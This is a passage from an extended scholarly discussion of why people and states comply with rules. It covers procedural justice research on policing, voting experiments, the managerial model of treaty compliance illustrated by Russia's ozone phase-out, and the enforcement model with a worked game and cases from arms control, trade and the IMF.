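Belief in the authorities' legitimacy may also affect how fair people think they are. Walters had earlier studied a large group of young men with long histories of delinquency. Their belief in the authorities' legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in legitimacy at 19. People who already respect the police may interpret police actions more charitably. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, looked at the order of events among young offenders and allowed for lasting differences between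 individuals. They concluded that it remains unclear whether fair policing makes this group see the police as more legitimate.

### Nagin and Telep's objection

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made the most influential criticism of this research in 2017 and updated it in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020). They accept that fairness, legitimacy and compliance are correlated in surveys, but they find a lack of evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly changes their beliefs about legitimacy, and that this change makes them obey.

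Tyler took this as a complaint that nobody had run the right randomised experiment. Nagin and Telep reply that their objection is about how people form these beliefs. A person's view of the police comes from a lifetime of influences, including family, neighbourhood, culture and history, so one polite traffic stop is unlikely to change it much. They also doubt that fair treatment can reduce crimes such as robbery and assault, because people accept the laws against them whatever they think of the police. They still want the police to treat people fairly, even if doing so has no effect on crime.

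They seem to be right about the surveys. But their point about lifetimes makes the theory harder to test. If beliefs about legitimacy change slowly, an experiment lasting a few months could miss an effect that years of fair treatment would produce.

### Experiments with the police

Several police forces have trained their officers to treat people more fairly, and researchers have compared the results with ordinary policing. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, pooled the evaluations of such programmes. According to the figures in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, the odds that people complied or cooperated were 62 percent higher where police used the fairer approach.

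The odds of a favourable view of police legitimacy were 58 percent higher, but with only seven evaluations this could have been chance. Walters and Bolger describe the review as showing that the programmes "did nothing to enhance legitimacy beliefs". That is too strong, because the estimate was positive but very imprecise. They more reasonably object that the compliance result combines obeying the law with cooperating with officers, since someone may willingly answer a friendly officer's questions and still drive too fast.

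Telep later helped run a much more careful test. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial on 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, which lasted nine months in each city. The trial randomly assigned half of the streets to officers who had 40 hours of training in giving people a say, staying neutral, showing respect and explaining their motives. The officers on the other streets had half a day of training in ordinary tactics for high-crime areas. Observers who did not know which officers had the longer training rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public.

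The trained officers behaved more fairly overall, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and were less often disrespectful. They also made over 60 percent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14 percent lower than on the comparison streets, and residents there were less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. But residents in both groups rated the police about equally legitimate, both on their own street and in the city as a whole.

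So crime fell without the change in belief that should cause it under Tyler's theory. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings do not support that part of the theory. They suggest that residents may have kept seeing untrained officers, who still did roughly half of the policing on these streets. The researchers also had trouble surveying Houston, where the pandemic forced them to use the telephone and only 17 percent of the sampled households answered.

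The drop in crime is less certain than the improvement in the officers' behaviour. Police records depend partly on what officers write down, and officers who make fewer arrests may record fewer crimes. The researchers point out that the drop was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers on both kinds of street made few arrests, so under-recording probably doesn't explain the whole drop. But calls from residents reporting crime were only about 9 percent lower, and in the six months after the trial the gap in recorded crime was about 10 percent. Either difference could be due to chance.

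### Groups that vote on their own rule

In many settings, people seem to follow rules better when they helped make them. Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. These cases don't show that participation causes obedience, because communities that run themselves democratically may have been more cooperative to begin with, or may choose better rules. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the rule the same and change only who chooses it.

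Tyran and Feld did this in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (2006), using a game about paying for something that everyone shares. They describe the set-up in an earlier version of the paper (2002), which has the same title as Tyler's book. Three anonymous players each received 20 points, which they could keep or put into a common pot. Each point in the pot gave every player half a point. The players ended up with 30 points each if they all gave everything, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. But whatever the others did, a player who kept all 20 points was 10 points better off than if she had given them away.

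Under the rule, players had to give everything or be fined. A severe fine of 14 points made breaking the rule a losing choice, but with a mild fine of 4 points, a selfish player would still gain 6 points by breaking it. In some sessions the experimenters imposed the fine, and in others the three players decided on it by majority vote. Everyone played each version only once, so nobody could build up a reputation.

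The severe fine stopped almost all free-riding. The mild fine made no significant difference when the experimenters imposed it, but when the players had voted for it, the common pot was about three times as large as with no rule. The fine was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

Tyran and Feld attribute compliance mainly to what players expect of each other, and little to feeling respected. Voting for the rule signals that a player intends to contribute, and most people are willing to contribute if they expect others to. But a group that accepts a fine also contains more players who wanted one, and they may have been more cooperative from the start. Tyran and Feld asked players what they would contribute under every possible result of the vote, which provided more information about each person but did not remove this selection problem.

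Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) separated the effect of voting from this selection effect in *Institutions and Behavior*. They recruited 276 students at Brown University and put them in groups of four. In each round, each student played a prisoner's dilemma with another member of the group. Both earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. Cheating was always the better choice for a selfish player, and by the tenth round only 7 percent of the students cooperated.

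The groups then voted on a fine that would cut the reward for cheating a cooperative partner from 60 points to 48. With the fine, cooperating with a cooperator earned slightly more points than cheating, but cooperating with a cheater still earned far fewer. A student who cared only about points should cooperate only if at least 94 percent sure that the partner would too.

After the vote, a computer randomly determined whether the vote counted. If it didn't, the computer also randomly determined whether the fine applied. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether their group or the computer had determined this, but not how many people had voted for the fine. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round after the fine took effect.

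| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row mixes the effect of voting with selection, since groups that chose the fine contained more people who had wanted it. The top row does not have this problem. Among students who voted for the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when their group's vote had decided the matter, and the gap stayed at 20 points or more in every later round. Dal Bó and colleagues also divided the 55-point difference in cooperation between groups that voted the fine in and groups that voted it down. They attribute 36 points to the fine itself, 14 to having chosen it democratically, and 4 to differences in who was in the groups.

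The middle row of the table fits poorly with Tyler's theory. Much of the promise of fair procedures is that they lead people, like the driver who lost her case, to accept decisions they opposed. But the students who voted against the fine and lost were no more cooperative than those who had the fine imposed on them. Only 17 students were outvoted in this way, so the evidence is weak. Their cooperation did rise for a few rounds in the middle of the game, which Dal Bó and colleagues attribute partly to these students meeting more cooperative partners.

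*The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, gives another reason to think that voting works mainly through what people expect of each other. It confirms the 2010 result with a different statistical method, but it also reports that voting had no effect in an experiment where people did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If taking part in a decision created a general duty to obey, voting should have helped there too.

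The effect of voting may also depend on what people are used to. In similar experiments with students and workers in China, participants cooperated most when the experimenters imposed the rule. People can also oppose a rule that would help them, as the 47 percent of Brown students who voted against it did. In *Experimental Evidence on the Workings of Democratic Institutions*, Dal Bó reports another experiment suggesting that support for a useful rule may depend on how well people understand the situation.

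### How much is established for individuals

It is well established that individuals who see an authority as fair also tend to see it as legitimate. There is good laboratory evidence that people who vote for a rule comply with it more when their vote counts, at least in small groups where each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results apply best to places like villages and firms. The field trials make it fairly likely that better treatment by officials can modestly improve behaviour.

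Nobody has convincingly shown Tyler's whole chain, in which fairer treatment raises belief in legitimacy and that belief then raises compliance. Showing this would take a trial that randomly varied how officials treated people and then tracked the same people's beliefs and conduct for several years. Such data are rare, and Kuen notes in *Reassessing the process-based model* that few researchers have studied how these beliefs affect what people actually do to help the police, especially over time. The evidence is weaker still for governments.

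## The managerial model: help, reporting and negotiation instead of punishment

Franck and Tyler both explain compliance by what people believe about a rule or an authority. But a government can fully accept a treaty and still break it, for example because nobody in the responsible ministry knows how to measure the emissions it promised to cut. Abram Chayes, a law professor at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, thought most violations were closer to this than to deliberate cheating. They recommended responding with reports, help and argument, and reserving punishment for the few egregious cases. This view became known as the managerial model.

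### Why Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) admit that they cannot prove that states usually comply, since nobody can count how often states obey. They think the realist view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as impossible to prove. So they treat both views as assumptions and pick the one more useful to people trying to improve compliance. Someone who assumes that states only calculate their own interests will think mostly about sanctions and overlook most of what treaty officials do.

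They give several reasons why the assumption is plausible. One is that following the rule saves time and staff, because once a government has joined a treaty, its officials don't have to weigh the pros and cons again. Ministries also run on routines, so an official who wants to break a treaty openly has to persuade colleagues who are used to following it.

States also tend to comply because treaties reflect the interests of the states that sign them. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the American position needed clearance from the Departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the budget office and several others. Chayes and Chayes think that this kind of bargaining changes what a government takes its interests to be. It also gives some officials a personal stake in compliance. For most of the GATT's first decade, many of the people at its meetings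 had helped draft it, and they would have found it embarrassing to break their own rules.

Governments also accept a norm that treaties bind. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence when no treaty forbade it, the United States would probably have responded with a limited military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged relations in every area. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Chayes and Chayes added that modern states need to be members in good standing of many international bodies, so a reputation for breaking rules is itself harmful.

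Their main evidence for a sense of obligation is the great care governments take in drafting treaties, which would be pointless if nobody felt bound. This evidence is fairly weak, because a government that expected others to retaliate for breaches would draft just as carefully.

### Why states break treaties without meaning to

Chayes and Chayes accept that some states cheat on purpose, and that some sign human rights treaties with little intention of keeping them, but they think this is unusual. They cite Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only forty interesting cases where the government seriously questioned whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. That number would also be low if the United States had mostly signed treaties that suited it. Downs and colleagues make a similar objection to the managerial model as a whole.

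Chayes and Chayes trace many other breaches to ambiguous treaty text. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. The Soviets then built one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The example also suggests that a government can use ambiguity deliberately, to test what other parties will tolerate. Franck would presumably have wanted a clearer rule, but Chayes and Chayes warn that detailed rules create loopholes, as the American tax code does.

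Limited capacity is the second cause. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the main chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help.

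Finally, change takes time, so judging compliance at a single moment can mislead. Drafters often allow for this by starting with weak obligations and tightening them over time. The 1985 ozone convention required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 percent cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase them out by 2000.

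### Tolerating some violations and avoiding sanctions

Chayes and Chayes think treaty members try to keep violations at an acceptable level instead of eliminating them, much as most American police forces ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. Members settle what level is acceptable by political bargaining, and that level depends on the stakes. The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years but never seriously considered leaving the ABM Treaty, because the radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain.

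Members react more sharply when a single defection could make a treaty collapse. In 1989 the members of the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade, although any country could legally opt out. Japan considered opting out, but accepted the ban after other members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto and the United States hinted at trade sanctions.

Chayes and Chayes object to sanctions mainly on practical grounds. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so states rarely use them. They can also seem illegitimate. Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that many observers have pointed out that only powerful states can enforce a treaty on their own. The punishment may also break the rules. When the United States used its own trade law to penalise countries for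 violating the GATT, critics said the penalties violated it too. Chayes and Chayes add that people rightly see a system as unjust if it secures compliance only through extensive coercion.

Their own cases complicate this argument. The whaling commission urged Japan for years to stop whaling, without success. Japan agreed to a temporary halt when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Together with the ivory case, this suggests that persuasion sometimes works because somebody could impose a penalty if it fails.

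### The tools, from reporting to sustained argument

Managing compliance usually starts with self-reporting, in which each government describes what it has done. This requires few resources and helps to identify countries that are struggling to comply, but a government can leave out whatever embarrasses it.

Treaty drafters can make it much easier for others to verify compliance by choosing carefully what to regulate. From 1954, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water. Compliance was poor, and stricter limits helped only a little, since nobody could easily measure what a tanker discharged in mid-ocean. In 1978 the member states instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the oil and water apart. The tanks were expensive, but shipping authorities could easily check for them, and compliance came close to 100 percent.

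If members disagree about what a rule means, they can use dispute settlement. But courts usually need the consent of both sides, and Victor found in 1996 that states had never used the elaborate dispute procedures in environmental treaties. Letting a body set up by the treaty interpret the rule is often easier. For example, the governing board of the International Monetary Fund interpreted the Fund's treaty as allowing it to attach economic conditions to its loans.

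If a government lacks the capacity to comply with a treaty, the other members can offer training, equipment or money. If it still does not comply, they keep arguing with it, which Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning". They ask the government to explain itself, examine each excuse, and deal with those that have some merit, for example by clarifying an unclear rule or paying for equipment the government says it cannot afford. Eventually the government has no excuse left and must either comply or openly defy the treaty, which even powerful states find uncomfortable.

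The Soviet government at first insisted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. After years of argument, it admitted that the radar breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and agreed to remove it. But the United States had also tied the issue to progress on future arms agreements, so keeping the radar could have held up those agreements.

### Russia and the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol's members used most of these tools on Russia in the 1990s. They had adopted a non-compliance procedure provisionally in 1990 and in final form in 1992. A committee of ten member countries hears cases. A member can report another member or itself, and the treaty's secretariat can also raise a case. The committee only makes recommendations. The meeting of all the members decides, and it can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including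 trading rights.

At first the committee mostly tried to get missing data. In 1993 it invited nine countries to explain why they had not reported. Six came, and five countries either brought their figures or sent them shortly before the meeting. Mauritania needed more pressure, and reported almost immediately after a threat to cut off its money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs under the treaty.

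Russia was a much harder case. In 1992 it accounted for about 7 percent of the world's use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals and 10 percent of production, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). The Soviet Union had joined the treaty in 1988 with the obligations of a rich industrial country, and Russia ratified stricter terms in January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet collapse. Later that year the members moved the deadline for ending most production and use up to 1 January 1996, and this change bound Russia automatically.

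In October 1994 Russia warned that it might not comply. The following May it issued a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine seeking five more years. The five countries had intended to ask the full meeting, but the committee treated the statement as an admission that they would not comply and took up the case. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) lists Russia and Bulgaria, both under review, among the committee members present that August.

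Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, reports Russia's arguments that the Soviet Union had made the original promise, that the Soviet collapse was beyond Russia's control, and that newer environmental treaties made allowances for former communist countries. Russia also complained that the treaty obliged it to help pay for countries richer than itself. By some measures Brazil had a higher income per person than Russia, yet Brazil could receive money from the Multilateral Fund, while Russia had to contribute and was over $54 million behind on its payments.

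The members decided the case in December 1995, and the terms are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. The members gave Russia no formal extension but accepted that it would phase out the chemicals gradually. Russia had to report every year, and foreign aid would depend on its settling any problems with the committee. It could keep exporting the chemicals to other former Soviet republics if they did not resell them. The decision vaguely implied a ban on exports to other industrial countries. It set no explicit limit on direct sales to developing countries, but Russia had to report them.

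Russia objected strongly that the members had gone straight to the harshest measure, and it demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that a decision still passed "by consensus" when only one country objected. The members had overridden a single objector only once before, on a technical matter. Even so, by February 1996 Russia was telling the secretariat about new limits on its exports.

The aid came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund outside the treaty. In May 1996 its council approved a $60 million grant in three instalments, starting with $8.6 million. Before releasing more, the GEF asked for confirmation that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. Belarus and Ukraine also had to submit plans, under similar conditions. Poland and Bulgaria seemed likely to comply in 1996.

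Weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, Russia's use of CFCs fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, although it should have been zero. The World Bank noticed that factories had little reason to switch to substitutes while CFCs stayed cheap, so it organised a second scheme to pay seven Russian producers to close. Ten countries pledged $19 million for this in October 1998, as the environmental news service edie reported in *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. The GEF also contributed.

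The members now set a deadline of 1 June 2000. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, they promised to treat Russia like a member in good standing as long as it kept to its plan, but warned that trade measures might follow if it did not. Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. It stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000, according to the Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*, and its figures for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out. Russia's compliance cost foreign donors roughly $70 million, including the $52.4 million the GEF had spent by the project's end.

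Russia finished about five years late, which is how much extra time it had requested. It got the time without a formal exemption, but had to accept reviews and conditions in return. The World Bank rated the outcome satisfactory but the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory.

It is hard to know what would have happened without the help. Russia admitted that it had met its targets up to 1995 only because its economy had collapsed. The treaty's technical panel thought that doing nothing might bankrupt the companies that used the chemicals, which would speed up the phase-out but eliminate thousands of jobs. But World Bank figures show that production rose from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, the last year before the factories closed, possibly because customers were stocking up. So the payments to close the factories probably made a difference.

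Russia also faced the threat of trade restrictions throughout. If it had left the treaty, it would have lost the right to sell these chemicals to members, and the 1998 warning raised the possibility of restrictions even if it stayed. Werksman thinks the aid probably mattered more than the vague export limits. Victor concludes from the committee's early cases that its "soft" methods worked better because they had a "hard" edge, and the political scientist Jonas Tallberg later argued for combining the two approaches. Russia's compliance was not voluntary in the sense used here, since payment and the threat of sanctions both helped to produce it.

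### Whether reporting works without force

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for workers' rights, is a better case for studying compliance without coercion because it has little power to punish. According to Ma's *International Monitoring and Labor Rights* (2025), a 2021 study by Tallberg, Faradj Koliev and Thomas Sommerer found that severe restrictions on labour rights decreased when ILO reports exposed violations. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons reached a similar conclusion in 2019 about the UN Convention against Torture, using data on the reports that governments submit to its expert committee. They think self-reporting helps mainly because activists, journalists and legislators at home can use the process to pressure the government.

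Other researchers have found that ILO conventions do little for workers or even make things worse. Ma suspects that the results vary with who supplies the information. One ILO committee relies mostly on what governments say about the conventions they have ratified. Another hears complaints from unions, employers' associations and international groups, whether or not the country has ratified any conventions. Ma compared the two committees using data on 177 countries from 1985 to 2012, and measured outcomes with a score for the right to form unions and bargain collectively that had separate parts for law and practice.

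Ma studied self-reporting by comparing countries that had ratified both main union conventions with similar countries that had not. The ratifying countries' laws improved by 0.15 to 0.2 of what Ma calls a standard error (probably a standard deviation), but Ma detected no change in practice. Only 23 countries came under this kind of monitoring during the period, so Ma could easily have missed a modest change. Ratification is also an imperfect stand-in for monitoring, because a government that ratifies may already be planning to change its laws.

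For the complaints committee, Ma measured how a country's scores changed the year after each new report. On average, the score for law rose by 0.07 points and the score for practice by 0.11. A typical country faced about six complaints over the whole period, each lasting two or three years, which might mean 15 reports. At the average rise per report, 15 reports would add about 1 point in law and 1.7 in practice. On this scale, a general ban on unions lowers a country's score by 10 points, and requiring official permission to join a union lowers it by 1. If the reports caused the improvement, their effect was small.

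The complaints may not have caused the improvement, because unions tend to complain when conditions are unusually bad, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. The score is also based partly on ILO reports, so it is not fully independent of the complaints. Ma's results held up in several checks, including one that left out Latin America, where complaints are most common.

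Ma's explanation is still plausible. When a government's own report points to a new law, a union can describe what the police did at a strike. In one case, after a complaint about the arrest of labour activists, the committee asked China for court records and received some of them. Outsiders also have a reason to be accurate, because they will want the committee to believe them next time. Pressure may play some part, though. Ma expects reports to work partly by helping other governments coordinate economic and social pressure, which can happen even when the organisation that issues the reports is weak.

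### Where the model needs fairness

Much of the managerial model would work regardless of what governments thought of the rules. A ministry that cannot count its chemicals will report better figures if somebody pays for staff and training. A factory owner will stop using CFCs after receiving new equipment and losing access to supplies. Separate ballast tanks on oil tankers keep oil out of the sea even if the captain thinks the treaty is unfair.

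Fairness matters more when the members have to judge an excuse or decide who gets help. Sustained argument works only if a government feels it owes the others an explanation, and a government can easily dismiss critics who seem biased. Russia had some grounds for doing so in 1995, because several of the developing countries that wanted tighter limits on its exports were competing with it for customers. Victor thinks the committee was more even-handed than the full meeting would have been, because it relied on technical experts and looked at each country separately. The committee also avoided the sensitive subject of Russia's unpaid contributions, since raising it might have discouraged Russia from discussing its problems at all.

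But Russia's conduct is not good evidence that fairness produced compliance. Russia thought the 1995 decision was unfair and largely carried it out anyway, while waiting for the next instalment of aid. A smaller, later breach is slightly better evidence of what the procedure can do without money. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes, to a country that had not accepted the rules on them. It then changed its regulations, and the members closed the case without further action, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* records. This breach is much closer to the ordinary violation that Chayes and Chayes had in mind, although it was probably easy for Russia to correct.

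## The enforcement model: why deeper agreements may need sanctions

Supporters of the managerial model think the rule on separate ballast tanks for oil tankers worked because inspectors could easily check for them. Downs and colleagues think penalties mattered too. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, or refuse to do business with it. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine.

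Political scientists call this explanation the enforcement model. States break rules when they gain from it, so a demanding agreement needs a credible threat of punishment. The threat need not be in the treaty. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts as punishment anything that would cancel the gain from cheating, such as withholding a loan, shutting the state out of some other agreement, or breaking the same agreement in return. A state that makes an effective threat never has to carry it out. The rarity of sanctions, which Chayes and Chayes cite as an argument against them, could therefore mean that the threats are working.

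Downs accepts that some agreements need no enforcement. If governments agree on one procedure for emergencies at sea, none of them gains by using another. Agreements on tariffs and weapons are different, because each government may want the others to observe the limits while it ignores them. The Brown University students faced the same temptation.

### Why depth makes cheating more tempting

Downs and colleagues agree with the managerial school that states mostly comply with treaties and rarely punish each other for violations. They think both facts hold because most treaties require so little that a government would gain almost nothing by breaking them.

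They illustrate this with two countries that each charge a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain if both cut. But a government that keeps its tariff while the other cuts gets a better export market and still protects its own industries. In their model, as the promised cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5 percent cut holds if each side knows that cheating would bring two periods without the treaty. Even a threat to abandon the treaty permanently supports a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how governments value protection, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

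The punishment has to outweigh what the cheat gained, which may be much more than the victim lost, so a proportionate response can be too weak. Downs and colleagues write that "Fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive", which is nearly the opposite of Franck's advice. In practice, though, other states have to carry out the punishment, and they may refuse if they think it excessive.

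### A worked example

A simpler game has the same structure. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real treaty.

Two states have an agreement of depth *d*. Each earns 4*d* points in every period that both keep it, so a deeper agreement is worth more. A state that cheats earns an extra *d*² points in that period. The other state then suspends the agreement for *k* periods, during which both earn nothing, and cooperation resumes afterward. The states care somewhat less about the future than the present. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 points today, and a point the period after that is worth 0.81.

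Suppose the depth is 3 and the punishment lasts one period. Cheating brings 9 extra points now and costs 12 points next period, which are worth 10.8 today, so the state complies. At a depth of 5, cheating brings 25 points and costs 20 next period, worth 18 today, so the state cheats. In general, a state complies as long as

*d*² ≤ 4*d* × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵏ).

Dividing both sides by *d* gives the greatest depth that the threat can support, which is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for a one-period punishment and 4 × 2.439, or about 9.8, for a three-period punishment.

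Suppose that officials regard the rule as legitimate, and that the discomfort of breaking it lowers their payoff by 4 points. This adds 4 to the right-hand side of the condition.

| Periods of punishment | Greatest depth without legitimacy | Greatest depth with a fixed cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Endless | 36.0 | 36.1 |

Without punishment, legitimacy alone supports an agreement up to a depth of 2. It raises the maximum depth by 0.9 when punishment lasts one period, but by only 0.4 when it lasts three. A state gains 4 points by cheating at a depth of 2 and 100 points at a depth of 10, so losing 4 points for breaking a legitimate agreement hardly matters at the greater depth.

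This result assumes that the cost stays at 4, which is questionable. Officials would probably find it harder to break a major arms treaty than to miss a reporting deadline. If the cost were one point for each unit of depth, the limits would be 4.6 and about 10.8, so legitimacy would add a full unit in both cases. If it were a quarter of the gain from cheating, the limits would be 4.8 and 13, and legitimacy would add more to the deeper agreement. The cost could also shrink with depth, because a government making large sacrifices may doubt that the burden is fair. Franck's theory does not settle which of these is right.

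Legitimacy might matter more through its effect on the other state. Suspending the agreement hurts the punisher as much as the cheat in this game, so a real government might well leave a violation unpunished. If it cared enough about the rule to suspend the agreement for two periods instead of one, the limit would rise from 3.6 to about 6.8, a much bigger gain than the cheat's own discomfort provides.

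The game also assumes that everyone notices cheating. If half of all violations go unseen, the expected punishment halves, and the limits fall to 1.8 and 4.9. Better monitoring would restore the limits, but only if the violations it detects are punished. Downs and colleagues make this point by citing Fred Iklé's article on arms control, "After Detection—What?"

### Arms control

If enforcement did not matter, states should have made many agreements that greatly changed their plans without any threat of sanctions. Downs and colleagues looked for such agreements among the arms treaties the United States had made since 1945 and found few.

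The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. Both could add missiles on submarines. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never came into force, would have cut the number of launchers and bombers. But it would have allowed a 40 percent increase in land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Together with the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, this could have increased the total number of nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent.

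Some later treaties are harder to dismiss as shallow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START (1991) cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. Neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that had produced the weapons was gone and its old plans were no longer a sensible baseline. They argue that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing postwar Germany with wartime Germany.

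This reply works better for START, which came months before the Soviet Union dissolved, than for the INF Treaty, which came four years before. They could also answer that each side knew the other would rebuild its missiles if it caught a violation, which is enforcement under Downs's broad definition. But then it is hard to think of an arms treaty without enforcement, or of evidence that could count against the theory.

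Downs and colleagues' best example of deliberate cheating is the violation of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. They consider the treaty the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and the one with the most violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Lack of capacity does not explain why a navy would build an oversized cruiser, and ambiguity is an unlikely explanation because a limit in tons is about as determinate as a rule can be.

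Two of their other examples are weaker. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, but the United States relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. That looks more like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe. The battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced, but Japan had left the treaty before it started building the ship.

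### Trade and the environment

Trade is a better test because the same group of states deepened its agreement over time. Under the GATT, governments often broke the rules to please domestic industries, even when they had the capacity to comply. For example, the European Community subsidised oilseed processing, Japan restricted imports of beef and citrus, and the United States kept quotas on sugar.

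The GATT's enforcement was weak, since the losing side could veto a ruling and members had used sanctions only once. The United States therefore often acted alone. Between 1974 and 1994 it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT. When the members agreed to much deeper commitments and created the WTO in 1995, they abolished the veto. A winning state could now retaliate unless every member, including the winner, objected. Downs and colleagues think the members would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this change.

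That is plausible, although governments that had become keener on free trade might have wanted both. The stronger system also proved fragile. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that it could no longer hear cases, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing. Downs and colleagues had partly foreseen the motive, arguing that political leaders prefer weak penalties because they expect to need trade protection themselves in the next recession.

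Downs reports a strong correlation (0.74) between the depth of environmental agreements and the extent of their enforcement. This mostly shows that negotiators combine demanding rules with penalties, not that the penalties produce compliance.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone looks like an exception, because many people regard it as both deep and cooperative. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that it mainly recorded cuts that CFC producers were already prepared to make. This may be true of the rich countries in 1987, but it fits Russia poorly, which needed five extra years and a good deal of foreign money.

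Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still emphasise enforcement because policymakers know roughly how to threaten a penalty but have little idea how to change another government's values.

### Whether treaties change states or screen them

The selection effect makes it hard to measure how treaties change states' behavior, since states may join mainly the agreements they would have kept anyway. The best-known dispute about this effect concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

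Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise, among other things, to let people obtain foreign currency for everyday international payments, such as paying for imports. IMF members can choose when to accept it, and the Fund does not directly reward those that do or punish those that don't. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted such payments in 26 percent of yearly observations, compared with 76 percent for countries that had not.

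Some of that gap may come from selection, so in a 2000 article Beth Simmons controlled for many economic and political differences between the countries. She still found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She explained this by arguing that breaking a public legal promise damages a government's reputation with investors.

Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) reanalysed the same data. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually pressed a country to remove its restrictions first and only then urged it to sign. The data also omit some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that let unobserved factors influence both the decision to sign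 and later behaviour.

She estimated that a country in its first year without restrictions was 13 percentage points less likely to bring them back if it had signed. From the second year, signing made almost no difference. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, which helps investors identify serious governments because the others would not go to the trouble of qualifying.

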